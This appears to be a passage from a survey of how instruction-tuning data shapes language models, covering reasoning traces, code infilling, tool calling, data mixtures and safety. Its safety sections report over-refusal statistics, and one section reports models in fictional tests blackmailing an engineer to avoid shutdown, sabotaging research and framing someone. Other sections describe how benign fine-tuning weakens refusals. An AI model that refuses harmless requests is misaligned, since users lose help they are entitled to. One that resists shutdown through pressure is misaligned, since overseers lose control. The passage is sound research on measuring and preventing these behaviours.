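| Qwen3-4B-Base, 100,000 from OpenThoughts3 | 59.0 | 60.0 | 58.2 | 52.7 |

Cutting the middle of the traces did no harm in any of the three cases. It may help, but the gains were only 1 to 2 points, and nearly all of the largest model's gain came from the 30 AIME problems. On coding tests, the 4-billion-parameter model did about equally well with whole and shortened traces.

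The steps still matter. The beginning of a trace usually sets out the problem and the end brings the answer together, while the middle often contains repeated checks and abandoned approaches. Removing steps at random lowered the largest model's average from 73.5 to 70.9, and having Claude Sonnet 4 compress the traces lowered it to 60.1, even though the researchers had asked it to keep the essential reasoning. Hwang and colleagues think that compression disrupts the wording and structure of the reasoning. Both results would also be expected if a student model learns best when each step follows from text still in the trace, since random cuts and summaries leave many small gaps, whereas cutting the middle leaves one large gap.

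### Code that passes its tests

Developers can filter coding solutions automatically by running each one on several inputs with known outputs and keeping only those that pass every test.

Suppose the task is to find the second-largest value in a list, and a solution sorts the list and returns the item before the last. It correctly returns 2 for the list 1, 2, 3, but for 3, 5, 5 it returns 5 instead of 3. A filter that tests only the first list would keep this faulty solution, and adding the second list would remove it. Filtering therefore removes only the errors that the tests catch, and it doesn't select for clear or efficient code unless the tests measure that too.

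For their first OpenThoughts dataset of 114,000 examples, Guha and colleagues ran unit tests on the code, checked the mathematics answers against known ones, and discarded traces that led to wrong results. OpenThoughts3 has no such filter. In the coding experiments for that dataset, the best method of selecting answers, a simple text classifier, did no better than keeping them all. Tests can ensure that more of the training answers work, but for long traces the evidence that this produces a better student model is weak.

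### A loss of skill at filling gaps

Programmers sometimes ask for whole functions, but they often want an editor to suggest the missing part of something they are already writing. Developers of code models train for this during pretraining by removing a piece of a program and having the model predict it from the code before and after the gap, with special markers separating the parts.

Instruction tuning often weakens this skill. Chang, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers*, compared base and tuned versions of two families of code models. These are the percentages of problems solved by two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder:

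| Task | 14B base | 14B tuned | 32B base | 32B tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in one line (HumanEval Infilling) | 73.3 | 54.9 | 73.0 | 70.3 |
| Fill in a block, condition or library call (SAFIM) | 62.9 | 55.3 | 69.7 | 57.4 |
| Fill in one line of a class (ClassEval) | 82.5 | 78.8 | 84.2 | 80.1 |
| Complete a function from its description (BigCodeBench) | 51.8 | 57.5 | 54.6 | 59.9 |
| Complete a method from its description (ClassEval) | 36.1 | 63.6 | 54.8 | 59.6 |

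The tuned models did better when given a description of what to write and worse when they had to infer it from the surrounding code. Larger models also declined, with the 33-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder falling from 64.3% to 11.0% on SAFIM. There were exceptions, including the smallest Qwen model, which improved on HumanEval Infilling after tuning.

Many of the failures occur because the model writes too much code. If a function that adds up prices is missing one line inside its loop, the correct output is that line, but a tuned model may write the whole function again. This code may be correct by itself and still break the program when the editor inserts it. The researchers examined 50 failures from each model. On HumanEval Infilling, unnecessary code accounted for 10% of the failures of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model and 48% of those of the tuned version. As with the short-answer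 datasets of 2023, some of the apparent loss of skill reflects a change in the form of the output.

The released models had been through their developers' whole post-training, so the comparison doesn't show how much damage instruction data does alone. Chang and colleagues therefore tuned the 7-billion-parameter base model on two public datasets. The first has 75,000 examples that a model wrote after seeing pieces of real open-source code, and the second has 110,000 made with Evol-Instruct. The average score for filling gaps fell only slightly, from 66.1 to 64.8 during the first stage and 64.6 during the second, with large swings between checkpoints. Scores on other tasks changed more, in both directions. By the end, ClassEval completion had risen from 35.9% to 59.3%, while BigCodeBench completion had fallen from 39.7% to 27.9%.

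More data also brought little improvement on some tests. The model solved 81.7% of HumanEval problems after training on 5% of the first dataset, and its score was the same at the end. On DS-1000, a set of data-science problems, its score stayed below 16% throughout the first dataset and reached 37.9% by the end of the second. Developers who want both kinds of coding help should test them separately, and a base model may be the better choice for suggestions inside an editor.

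### Tool calls depend on the examples' format

Training data for a skill can make a model worse at it. In the earlier comparison of tool-calling datasets, training on Glaive lowered the average score on a test from another dataset, xLAM, from 73.7% to 64.8%. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* used three public datasets, xLAM, ToolACE and Glaive, and counted a response as correct only if it reproduced every expected call.

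The contents of the datasets suggest why. In xLAM, examples average 1.69 calls, and 54% need several calls at once. Glaive has no examples with several calls at once, and 73% of its examples have no call. A model that imitates Glaive learns to make one call or none, which is often wrong on xLAM. Glaive also shrank by 58.5% when the researchers removed near-duplicates.

The damage depended on the size of the model:

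| Qwen3 model | xLAM score before training | After training on Glaive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 66.0 | 45.5 |
| 1.7B | 68.1 | 43.5 |
| 4B | 76.6 | 68.4 |
| 8B | 75.3 | 74.4 |
| 14B | 77.8 | 76.7 |
| 32B | 78.3 | 80.5 |

The two smallest models lost more than 20 points, while the largest gained slightly. The results also depended on the training method. Using Glaive for reinforcement learning instead of instruction tuning gave an average of 76.5% on xLAM, above the untrained score. But with ToolACE, reinforcement learning did worse than instruction tuning, averaging about 63% on xLAM compared with 75.3%.

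A mixture of the three datasets, with up to 20,000 examples from each, avoided the problem. A model instruction-tuned on this mixture scored 82.5% on xLAM, about 5 points below one trained on xLAM's own data. For the 4-billion-parameter model, LoRA worked better than updating every weight. After training on xLAM, the model scored 88.0% on xLAM with LoRA and 80.4% with every weight updated. LoRA had a similar advantage on ToolACE.

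### Office tasks and software engineering

Training a model on one kind of work can also improve its performance on another. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, trained a 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on 363 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research. None of the tasks involved software engineering, but the model then solved 26.3% of the problems on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing issues in real code repositories, up from 20.5% before training.

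The trained model solved about 42 more of the 731 problems than the original did, a larger gain than chance variation among the test problems would explain. It solved 77 problems that the original had failed, so it must also have failed about 35 that the original had solved.

The model also worked differently. It ran a formal test in 73.3% of its attempts, up from 37.5%, and added an average of 112 lines of code, down from 416. It also reread less material. Ritchie and colleagues argue that long office tasks teach a model to keep track of its goals and check its work, and that these habits are useful in software too. Their explanation is plausible, but they based it on cases in which the original model failed and the trained one succeeded. Those cases can illustrate the improvement, but not how common each change was.

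The result also doesn't measure what 363 instruction examples can do. The model first had supervised training on 3,000 records of another model, Kimi K2.6, doing office tasks. It then had reinforcement learning on all 363 tasks, with eight attempts at a time and a reward for each requirement it met. Ritchie and colleagues report scores only for the starting and finished models, so we don't know how much each stage contributed. Some of the new habits may have come from imitating Kimi K2.6, regardless of what the tasks were about.

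They trained one model once, so another run or another model might not show the same gain. They also didn't train a comparison model on an equal amount of software-engineering data, which might have raised the score more.

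## How does the choice of data change safety?

Data that improve a skill can also make a model less safe. In their 2023 comparison of twelve datasets, Wang and colleagues tested the trained models for hateful text with ToxiGen and for common misconceptions with TruthfulQA. Code-Alpaca gave LLaMA 13B its best single-attempt coding score and its worst toxicity score.

| Training data | Toxic output (ToxiGen) | Truthful and informative (TruthfulQA) |
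|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 82.6 | 23.6 |
| SuperNI | 77.3 | 26.2 |
| CoT | 43.9 | 35.5 |
| FLAN v2 | 61.4 | 33.4 |
| Dolly | 78.9 | 32.9 |
| OpenAssistant | 5.2 | 48.6 |
| Self-Instruct | 89.3 | 22.4 |
| Unnatural Instructions | 55.7 | 31.7 |
| Alpaca | 58.1 | 39.8 |
| Code-Alpaca | 92.0 | 26.7 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 1.2 | 56.7 |
| Baize | 41.2 | 43.9 |
| ShareGPT | 2.5 | 60.0 |

Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca have the same requests, so the fall in toxic output from 58.1% to 1.2% must come from GPT-4's answers.

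Comparisons with the base model are less reliable because the researchers cut off its output at the first line break but let the tuned models write up to 512 tokens. The tuned models therefore had more room to produce something toxic, which may explain part of Code-Alpaca's apparent increase in toxicity. The effects also varied with model size. After training on OpenAssistant, the 7B model still gave toxic output for 39.2% of prompts.

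### Refusals inherited from a teacher

Models trained on GPT answers were less toxic than the GPT models themselves. ChatGPT produced toxic text for 27.7% of the ToxiGen prompts and GPT-4 for 10.6%. Wang and colleagues suggest that models trained on their answers overfit to refusals and decline anything even moderately toxic, while the GPT models balance refusal with helpfulness. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) also note in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* that models trained on ShareGPT inherit some of ChatGPT's safeguards.

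A model can probably learn to refuse from a small number of examples, because refusals tend to open with much the same words whatever the request. Learning when not to refuse is harder, because it takes examples of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

Wang and colleagues didn't measure how often their models refused harmless requests, and a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on ToxiGen. TruthfulQA gives some indirect evidence about refusals because it also requires answers to be informative. Larger models stated more correct facts but hedged and refused more often, so their scores hardly improved. The 13B model trained on the mixture of seven datasets gave toxic output for only 0.1% of prompts, but it scored 41.6% on TruthfulQA, compared with 60.0% for training on ShareGPT alone.

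Human-written training data can also be a source of refusals. Bianchi and colleagues found that Guanaco, a model trained on part of the volunteer-written OpenAssistant data, gave unsafe answers to 24 of 50 malicious instructions, compared with 44 of 50 for a LLaMA model trained on Alpaca.

A student model trained on a cautious teacher's responses does not necessarily become cautious. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that training three chat models on a teacher's safe responses made them easier to jailbreak. Training only on simple refusals reversed the effect in two of the three, but GSM8K scores fell either way. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) covers seven teachers and six students, and reports that students trained on stronger models' reasoning about safety still sometimes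 behaved unsafely.

ToxiGen and TruthfulQA also leave out much of what developers mean by safety, including requests for help with a crime and harmless questions on sensitive subjects that a model ought to answer. They test only what a model writes, whereas an agent with access to email or files can do harm through its actions.

### Harmless data can weaken refusals

The base LLaMA models had no safety training to lose. Many developers instead start from a chat model that already refuses harmful requests and tune it for their own purposes. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested what ordinary data does to such models. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat for one pass on Alpaca or Dolly, then gave them 330 harmful instructions. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. These are the percentages that received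 a 5:

| Model | Before Alpaca | After Alpaca | Before Dolly | After Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5 | 31.8 | 4.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.3 | 16.1 | 0.6 | 12.1 |

The starting rates differ because each dataset has its own system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation.

Newer models have the same weakness. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 tuned versions of eight chat models. In the main experiment, they trained seven of the models on 1,600 examples from each of five harmless datasets, with three runs for each model and dataset. Alpaca raised compliance with harmful requests by at least 10 points in all 21 runs, Dolly in 18 and Code-Alpaca in 15. GSM8K and a set of medical exam questions mostly had little effect, although GSM8K raised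 one model's compliance by 23 to 35 points. Repeating a run with a different random seed changed compliance by up to 26 points, so a single run is weak evidence of a dataset's effect.

General instruction data may damage safety more than mathematics data does because its requests look more like harmful ones, often using the same verbs ("write", "explain", "list"), and its answers nearly always comply. A model trained on this data can learn to start every answer by complying.

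Qi and colleagues named forgetting as one possible cause. Cao and colleagues tested one form of it, in which the model can no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. For each original model, they trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity, to separate the two kinds of request, then used it unchanged on the tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probe worked as well as before in every version, including those that complied with most harmful requests. At the last token before the answer begins, the internal states for harmful requests had moved towards those for harmless ones. In the versions with weakened refusals, the median separation at that token was 38% of the original.

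These models apparently still detect harmful requests but are less likely to refuse them. The probe can't show whether a model uses the information it detects. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly argues that training on harmless data disrupts a mechanism near the model's output that produces refusals. On this account, refusals are easy to lose and fairly easy to restore.

### Safety examples and over-refusal

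The simplest remedy is to add examples of refusals to the training data. Bianchi and colleagues took 2,000 hostile questions from a public Anthropic collection and had GPT-3.5 Turbo turn them into instructions and write safe answers. They added between 100 and 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 from Alpaca and trained three base models on the mix. Adding as few as 100 made the models' answers less harmful, and 500 to 1,000 were enough for a large improvement.

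The 7B LLaMA model trained with 2,000 safety examples gave overcautious answers to more than half of 50 harmless prompts from XSTest, a test of over-refusal with questions such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" Neither the standard benchmarks nor the preference evaluation revealed this. The model's scores on three question-answering tests hardly changed, and its AlpacaEval win rate was 33.0%, compared with 30.2% without safety examples.

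The form of the examples also mattered. Models trained to refuse harmful questions were more likely to comply with harmful instructions than models trained to refuse harmful instructions.

When fine-tuning weakens a model's earlier safety training, adding safety examples to the data may not fully restore its safety. Qi and colleagues added such examples to Alpaca before tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on it. The share of very harmful answers fell from 31.8% without them to 21.8% with 250 examples, 19.7% with 500 and 22.1% with 1,000, but stayed far above the 5.5% measured before tuning.

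Over-refusal is also a problem for reasoning models. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) compares a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with two versions that other researchers had tuned for safety. The original refused 1.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts, and the tuned versions refused 41.2% and 36.4%.

Contrastive examples are harmless requests that look harmful, paired with helpful answers. Developers train on them alongside refusals of harmful requests to keep models from refusing harmless ones. For example, if a dataset contains refusals of questions about how to kill a person, a model could learn to refuse any request containing "How can I kill". If the dataset also answers "How can I kill the weeds in my garden?", that shortcut gives the wrong result, so the model has to take account of what the user wants to kill.

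Ordinary harmless examples don't work well for preventing a safety-trained model from refusing harmless requests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes how harmless wording in harmful training requests comes to trigger refusals by itself. The researchers extracted this wording and wrote harmless requests that used it. When Llama 2 was trained on safety data combined with Alpaca, it refused harmless requests sharply more often. Replacing Alpaca with the matched requests kept these refusals much lower, and the matched set could also be much smaller than the Alpaca set.

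Other researchers collect contrastive examples from the model being trained. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses public prompts that ask for something harmless but imitate attempts to get round safeguards, for instance by proposing a role-play. The model answers each prompt four times, and the researchers keep one answer that isn't a refusal as the training target. An 8-billion-parameter model refused 17.5% of the time. If refusals occurred at random, 99.9% of the prompts would have produced a usable answer, but only 91% did. The model must therefore refuse some prompts consistently. The method discards those prompts, although they are probably the ones the model most needs to learn from.

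*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) trains on XSTest's 250 harmless prompts and also uses them as one of its five tests of over-refusal, so only the other four show whether the training carries over to new prompts.

Developers can also remove the examples that do the most damage. *DataShield* (Wu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) scored training examples by whether three chat models represented them internally more like safe or unsafe answers, then dropped the riskiest ones. After training on all of Alpaca, Google's Gemma 3 12B gave harmful answers to 24.2% of prompts on one test. Filtering lowered this to 8.8%, while removing examples at random lowered it only to 22.1%. The filtered model's usefulness score fell slightly, from 69.8 to 69.4. Much of the damage from Alpaca therefore seems to come from a limited part of the dataset.

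### Measuring safety alongside the skill gained

A loss of safety is hard to interpret without knowing what the training achieved. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, argue that earlier studies often chose their training settings arbitrarily, whereas a developer would choose the settings that work best for the task. They trained four chat models on tasks with checkable answers and kept the most accurate version of each. They then asked 1,840 harmful questions and had Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, judge the answers. Some of the results, in percentages:

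| Model | Training task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 42.1 | 87.3 | 9.4 | 17.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 45.9 | 68.5 | 5.1 | 6.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Science questions with reasoning | 48.1 | 74.1 | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | GSM8K | 57.7 | 72.8 | 27.0 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | ARC (multiple-choice science) | 78.2 | 86.9 | 27.0 | 48.7 |

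Harmless data made some models safer. Qwen3 4B improved by 15 points on GSM8K and gave less than a third as many harmful answers as before. Its poor safety result after training on ARC is largely a measurement error. ARC's training answers are single letters, so the model began answering harmful questions with single letters too, and Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe.

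The choice of safety test could also reverse a result. After training on GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B appeared safer than the original model on one set of harmful questions and less safe on another. This may help explain why *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training the same model on GSM8K caused a substantial loss of safety, while Cao and colleagues found almost none.

Accuracy also matters when comparing remedies. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tried SafeLoRA, which limits the weight changes most likely to affect safety. On GSM8K, the safest version of Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 2.5% of questions, but its accuracy fell from 68.5% to 49.7%. Another version gave harmful answers to 3.2% of questions and had an accuracy of 67.8%. Most developers would want the second version, even though the first is slightly less harmful.

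### Do reasoning traces erode safeguards?

Training on reasoning traces can weaken refusals even if the traces contain nothing harmful. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 chat models on 10,000 distilled examples of mathematics, coding and general reasoning. On 300 harmful prompts, the share of harmful answers rose from 10.0% to 20.3% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 13.3% to 25.3% for the 7-billion-parameter model. Both increases are more than three standard errors. The models gained little from the training, with scores on graduate-level science questions changing by less than 3 points.

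Not every model loses safety while keeping its reasoning ability. Zhu and colleagues looked for this combination in a larger Qwen2.5 model, a Gemma model and a Ministral model, and didn't find it in any of them. The Ministral model's reasoning got much worse, but it gave no more harmful answers than before.

As in Cao and colleagues' experiments, a probe could still detect harmful requests using the affected models' internal states. Zhu and colleagues then added a training penalty for shifts in those states along the direction that separates refusal from compliance. This restored safety in both models and preserved their reasoning scores.

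In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models with matching instruction-tuned ones on a wider range of tests. For models trained on reasoning traces, the average toxicity score rose from 17.7% to 41.9%. In a separate comparison, models distilled from stronger reasoning models scored 20% on safety, while the instruction-tuned versions scored 80%.

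The models trained on traces also refused more harmless requests. When Kini and colleagues asked them to judge whether everyday actions were wrong, refusals rose from 0.5% to 82.7%. Toxicity and over-refusal can therefore increase together, so measuring only one could mislead. Some of these refusals may be failures to answer in the expected form, since the same models answered almost no ordinary questions about recent news correctly. Kini and colleagues recommend publishing safety results alongside reasoning scores.

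### Teaching the reasons for good behaviour

Refusing harmful requests is only part of safe behaviour for a model that acts as an agent. In a 2025 study, Anthropic placed models in fictional dilemmas, and some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested which training data would prevent such behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4. It averaged results from three similar tests, covering blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

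| Added training data | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour and ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same kind of data, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Examples of good behaviour had little effect by themselves, even though the situations closely matched the test. Answers that also explained the ethical reasons worked much better. But training on similar dilemmas didn't improve results in separate automated audits for misbehaviour in a wider range of situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations unlike its training data it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

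The advice data is much less like the test. A user describes a dilemma and the model recommends what to do, without using tools or facing a threat to itself. Training on this data reduced misaligned behaviour in the test by as much as training on 28 times more data with dilemmas similar to the test's. The resulting model also had the best overall score in the audits.

Most of this effect comes from the quality of the answers. In the last step of making the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped that step, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 19%, close to the rate with no added data.

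Anthropic ran these experiments on its own models, mostly small and medium-sized, and used its own audits. The results are good evidence that a low score on a safety test can overstate how much a model has improved. It is still unknown whether advice data would work as well for an open base model, since Claude Sonnet 4 had already been through extensive safety training.

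## How should datasets be combined, and how much data is enough?

Each dataset improves some skills and neglects or weakens others, so developers who want a general assistant usually train it on several at once. In 2023 Wang and colleagues did this in the simplest way, joining datasets end to end without adjusting their proportions. Their first mixture contained the human-written FLAN v2, CoT, Dolly and OpenAssistant. The second added GPT4-Alpaca, Code-Alpaca and ShareGPT, whose answers came from models. These are the results for LLaMA 13B:

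| Test | Human mixture | Human and GPT mixture | Best single dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 50.2 | 49.3 | 50.6 (FLAN v2) |
| GSM8K | 38.5 | 40.5 | 40.0 (CoT) |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 39.6 | 43.3 | 41.9 (CoT) |
| TyDiQA | 47.0 | 45.6 | 50.2 (SuperNI) |
| HumanEval pass@10 | 25.0 | 35.9 | 36.6 (GPT4-Alpaca) |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 35.0 | 56.5 | 70.5 (ShareGPT) |
| Average | 39.2 | 45.2 | 42.0 (ShareGPT) |

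The larger mixture had the best average but the best score on only two of the six tests, and it beat CoT on GSM8K by just one question out of 200. Its advantage was having no serious weakness on the five benchmarks. It came within 5 points of the best single dataset on each, whereas ShareGPT was 13 points behind on GSM8K and 20 behind on TyDiQA. Part of the gain may come from quantity, because the mixture has about 491,000 examples and ShareGPT has 169,000.

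For the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, the mixture's lead over ShareGPT shrank to 0.4 points (56.7 against 56.3). ShareGPT matched or beat the mixture on every test except TyDiQA, where it scored 25 points lower. TyDiQA penalises long answers, so the case for this mixture is much weaker at that size.

### How Tülu 3 was built

Lambert and colleagues chose the contents of Tülu 3 (2024) by repeated testing:

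1. They trained Llama 3.1 on their previous mixture, Tülu 2, and looked for skills in which it lagged behind the best models.
2. For each weak skill, they collected or generated data and looked for the mixture that gave the highest score on that skill, ignoring all other tests. This gave them an approximate upper limit for each skill.
3. They combined the separate mixtures into one.
4. They added or removed datasets to bring lagging skills closer to their limits, and cut down very large sources. For example, they used only 50,000 of the nearly 22 million examples in OpenMathInstruct 2.
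5. They removed training examples that overlapped with the tests.

For the last step, they compared the requests in the training data with the test questions. A token in a test question counted as matched if it was part of a run of eight tokens that also appeared in a training request. If a single request matched more than half of a question's tokens, the two overlapped. They treated a dataset as contaminated if it overlapped with more than 2% of the questions in any test. They dropped some contaminated datasets and removed only the matching examples from others, including 11.3% of NuminaMath-TIR, a mathematics set, and 3.5% of Evol CodeAlpaca. Scores fell slightly afterwards, as one would expect if some of the earlier gains came from familiar questions.

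An 8-billion-parameter Llama averaged 60.1 over twelve tests when trained on the final mixture, up from 48.3 with Tülu 2. The gains were largest in the skills the researchers had targeted. Scores on IFEval rose from 42.3 to 72.8 and on GSM8K from 60.4 to 76.2, while MMLU hardly changed (61.8 to 62.1) and TruthfulQA fell from 49.4 to 46.8. Because the researchers used these tests to choose the data, the average gain could be smaller on other tests.

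### What each part adds

Lambert and colleagues then ran ablations, removing one group of data at a time and training the 8-billion-parameter model again:

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH | IFEval | HumanEval pass@10 | MMLU | AlpacaEval 2 | Safety | Average of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 76.2 | 31.5 | 72.8 | 86.2 | 62.1 | 12.4 | 93.1 | 60.1 |
| Without mathematics | 64.1 | 23.5 | 70.6 | 86.0 | 62.2 | 12.0 | 93.5 | 58.2 |
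| Without persona data | 76.8 | 30.1 | 53.6 | 84.5 | 62.4 | 13.5 | 93.9 | 58.6 |
| Without safety data | 76.9 | 32.6 | 71.0 | 84.5 | 62.0 | 12.4 | 74.7 | 58.0 |
| Without WildChat | 75.8 | 31.8 | 70.1 | 85.3 | 61.0 | 7.5 | 95.2 | 58.9 |

Removing each dataset mostly affected the skill it was meant to teach. Safety data raised the safety score by 18 points and barely reduced other skills. Removing WildChat, the log of real conversations, had a broader effect. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell by two fifths, and several other scores fell by 1 to 3 points.

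To find out how much scores vary by chance, Lambert and colleagues repeated the training on the full mixture with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. The 8-billion-parameter model's average score ranged from 59.8 to 60.1 over five runs, so the ablations' drops of 1.2 to 2.1 points are probably real. The 70-billion-parameter model's average varied far more, from 70.0 to 72.6 over three runs. At that size, a single run per ablation couldn't have distinguished drops this small from chance.

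Scores on individual tests vary more than their average does. Given the number of questions in each test, GSM8K falls by about seven standard errors without mathematics data, IFEval by about seven without persona data, and AlpacaEval 2 by about three without WildChat. The 1.7-point falls in HumanEval amount to about three of its 164 problems and could easily be due to chance.

The persona results show that an ablation can understate a dataset's value, because it measures only what the dataset adds to the rest of the mixture. Lambert and colleagues write that GSM8K falls without persona data, but their table shows a slight rise. Persona examples make up about two thirds of the mathematics data, so the other third was apparently enough for GSM8K. Nothing else in the mixture replaced the persona set for precise instructions. That set makes up 3% of the examples and probably accounts for most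 of the 19-point difference in IFEval, although it covers the same types of constraint as the test.

The choice of base model can matter more than any of these datasets. Training Qwen 2.5 7B instead of Llama 3.1 8B on the full mixture raised the MATH score from 31.5 to 49.4. That 17.9-point increase is more than twice the gain from all the mathematics data.

### Counting examples or tokens

Long answers supply more of the training signal only if the loss counts every token equally. Suppose a batch contains two answers with $n_1$ and $n_2$ tokens and total losses $l_1$ and $l_2$. The training software can average the loss in two ways:

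$$L_{\text{tokens}} = \frac{l_1 + l_2}{n_1 + n_2} \qquad\qquad L_{\text{examples}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{l_1}{n_1} + \frac{l_2}{n_2}\right)$$

If a batch contains two answers of 10 and 990 tokens, averaging the loss over all tokens gives the long answer 99% of the weight, while averaging within each answer first gives it 50%. Lambert and colleagues found that a widely used training library switched from the first method to the second when it processed a batch in pieces to save memory. Their models had been scoring lower than models trained with other software, and they traced the gap largely to this switch. They fixed it by summing the loss instead of averaging it, which gives every token equal weight and generally improved scores on their early mixtures.

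Two teams could therefore train on the same published mixture in effectively different proportions. The difference is greatest for mixtures that combine short chat answers with long reasoning traces.

### Tülu 3, SmolTalk and a smaller mixture of both

Djuhera and colleagues compared Tülu 3 with SmolTalk by training Llama-3.1-8B on each with the same settings. They also selected 808,000 examples from the two to build TuluTalk, which is 14% smaller than Tülu 3 and 23% smaller than SmolTalk.

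| Test | Base model | Tülu 3 | SmolTalk | TuluTalk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 50.6 | 74.4 | 74.8 | 74.8 |
| IFEval | 12.5 | 74.1 | 74.5 | 74.8 |
| HumanEval pass@1 | 34.8 | 58.5 | 54.5 | 56.5 |
| MMLU | 65.0 | 62.9 | 62.9 | 63.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 46.5 | 39.1 | 45.5 | 43.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 45.2 | 46.4 | 55.7 | 53.2 |
| Average of 14 tests | 41.7 | 50.3 | 51.4 | 51.6 |

The two original mixtures produced surprisingly similar models. Tülu 3 has a much larger share of mathematics, yet the GSM8K scores are almost the same. Tülu 3's lead in coding is about seven problems, which could be due to chance. SmolTalk's higher average comes entirely from BIG-Bench Hard and TruthfulQA, since the differences on the other twelve tests roughly cancel out.

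To develop the recipe for TuluTalk, Djuhera and colleagues first sampled about 100,000 examples from each mixture. They used the judge model's labels to keep only requests rated excellent whose answers also scored highly, which left about 80,000 examples. This filter lowered the HumanEval score to 48.8, from 50.6 for the Tülu 3 sample and 52.4 for the SmolTalk sample. It also changed the balance of tasks. For example, requests for information made up 12% of the selection, compared with 25% of Tülu 3 and 20% of SmolTalk.

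The researchers then added about 3,000 examples from the task categories that had shrunk, accepting slightly lower quality ratings. GSM8K rose from 66.6 to 69.5 and HumanEval from 48.8 to 51.2, although the HumanEval gain is only four problems. The SmolTalk sample still had a slightly higher average (48.9 against 48.6).

With the full datasets, TuluTalk's lead over SmolTalk is 0.2 points, no larger than the variation between seeds in Tülu 3. But the researchers repeated the comparison on four smaller base models, and TuluTalk had the highest average each time, by 0.2 to 0.5 points. If the three mixtures were equally good, TuluTalk would have a 1 in 243 chance of winning all five comparisons. So the improvement is probably real but very small, and TuluTalk's main benefit is shorter training time.

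### From a thousand examples to nine million

The experiments for TuluTalk also show that returns diminish quickly as data is added. The sample of about 100,000 examples from Tülu 3 raised the base model's average by 6.3 points, and the full mixture, more than nine times larger, raised it by 8.6. For SmolTalk, the gains were 7.1 and 9.6 points. In both cases, about a tenth of the data produced about three quarters of the improvement.

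Some skills benefit more than others from more data. Training on the full Tülu 3 mixture instead of the sample raised GSM8K from 65.9 to 74.4 and IFEval from 66.0 to 74.1, but left MMLU at about 63 and lowered TruthfulQA from 50.8 to 46.4. Lambert and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained on different fractions of their mixture. The average score kept rising up to the full amount, with large gains on GSM8K, while TruthfulQA fell.

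These results seem to conflict with the claim behind LIMA that 1,000 carefully chosen examples can be enough. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) challenge it directly in *Style Outweighs Substance*, a paper mainly about model judges. They took models trained on many public datasets and tested them on a large collection of benchmarks for knowledge, instruction following and safety. Larger datasets gave better results in all three areas, especially instruction following. They conclude that the size of a dataset and the diversity of its requests predict a model's scores better than the method used to select the data.

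Size is an imperfect predictor even in their own results. These are three of the datasets, before any preference training:

| Dataset | Examples | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat | 200,000 | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 |
| Tülu mixture | 330,000 | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 |
| Magpie | 450,000 | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 |

Magpie is the largest of the three and has the lowest scores for instruction following and safety. The Tülu mixture combines many sources, so its lead fits the researchers' point about diversity better than their point about size. The datasets also differ in who wrote the answers and in the length of the answers, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of diversity or size.

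Like the results from Harada and colleagues, this evidence against LIMA comes mainly from benchmarks, so it doesn't contradict the original finding that people liked the model's answers.

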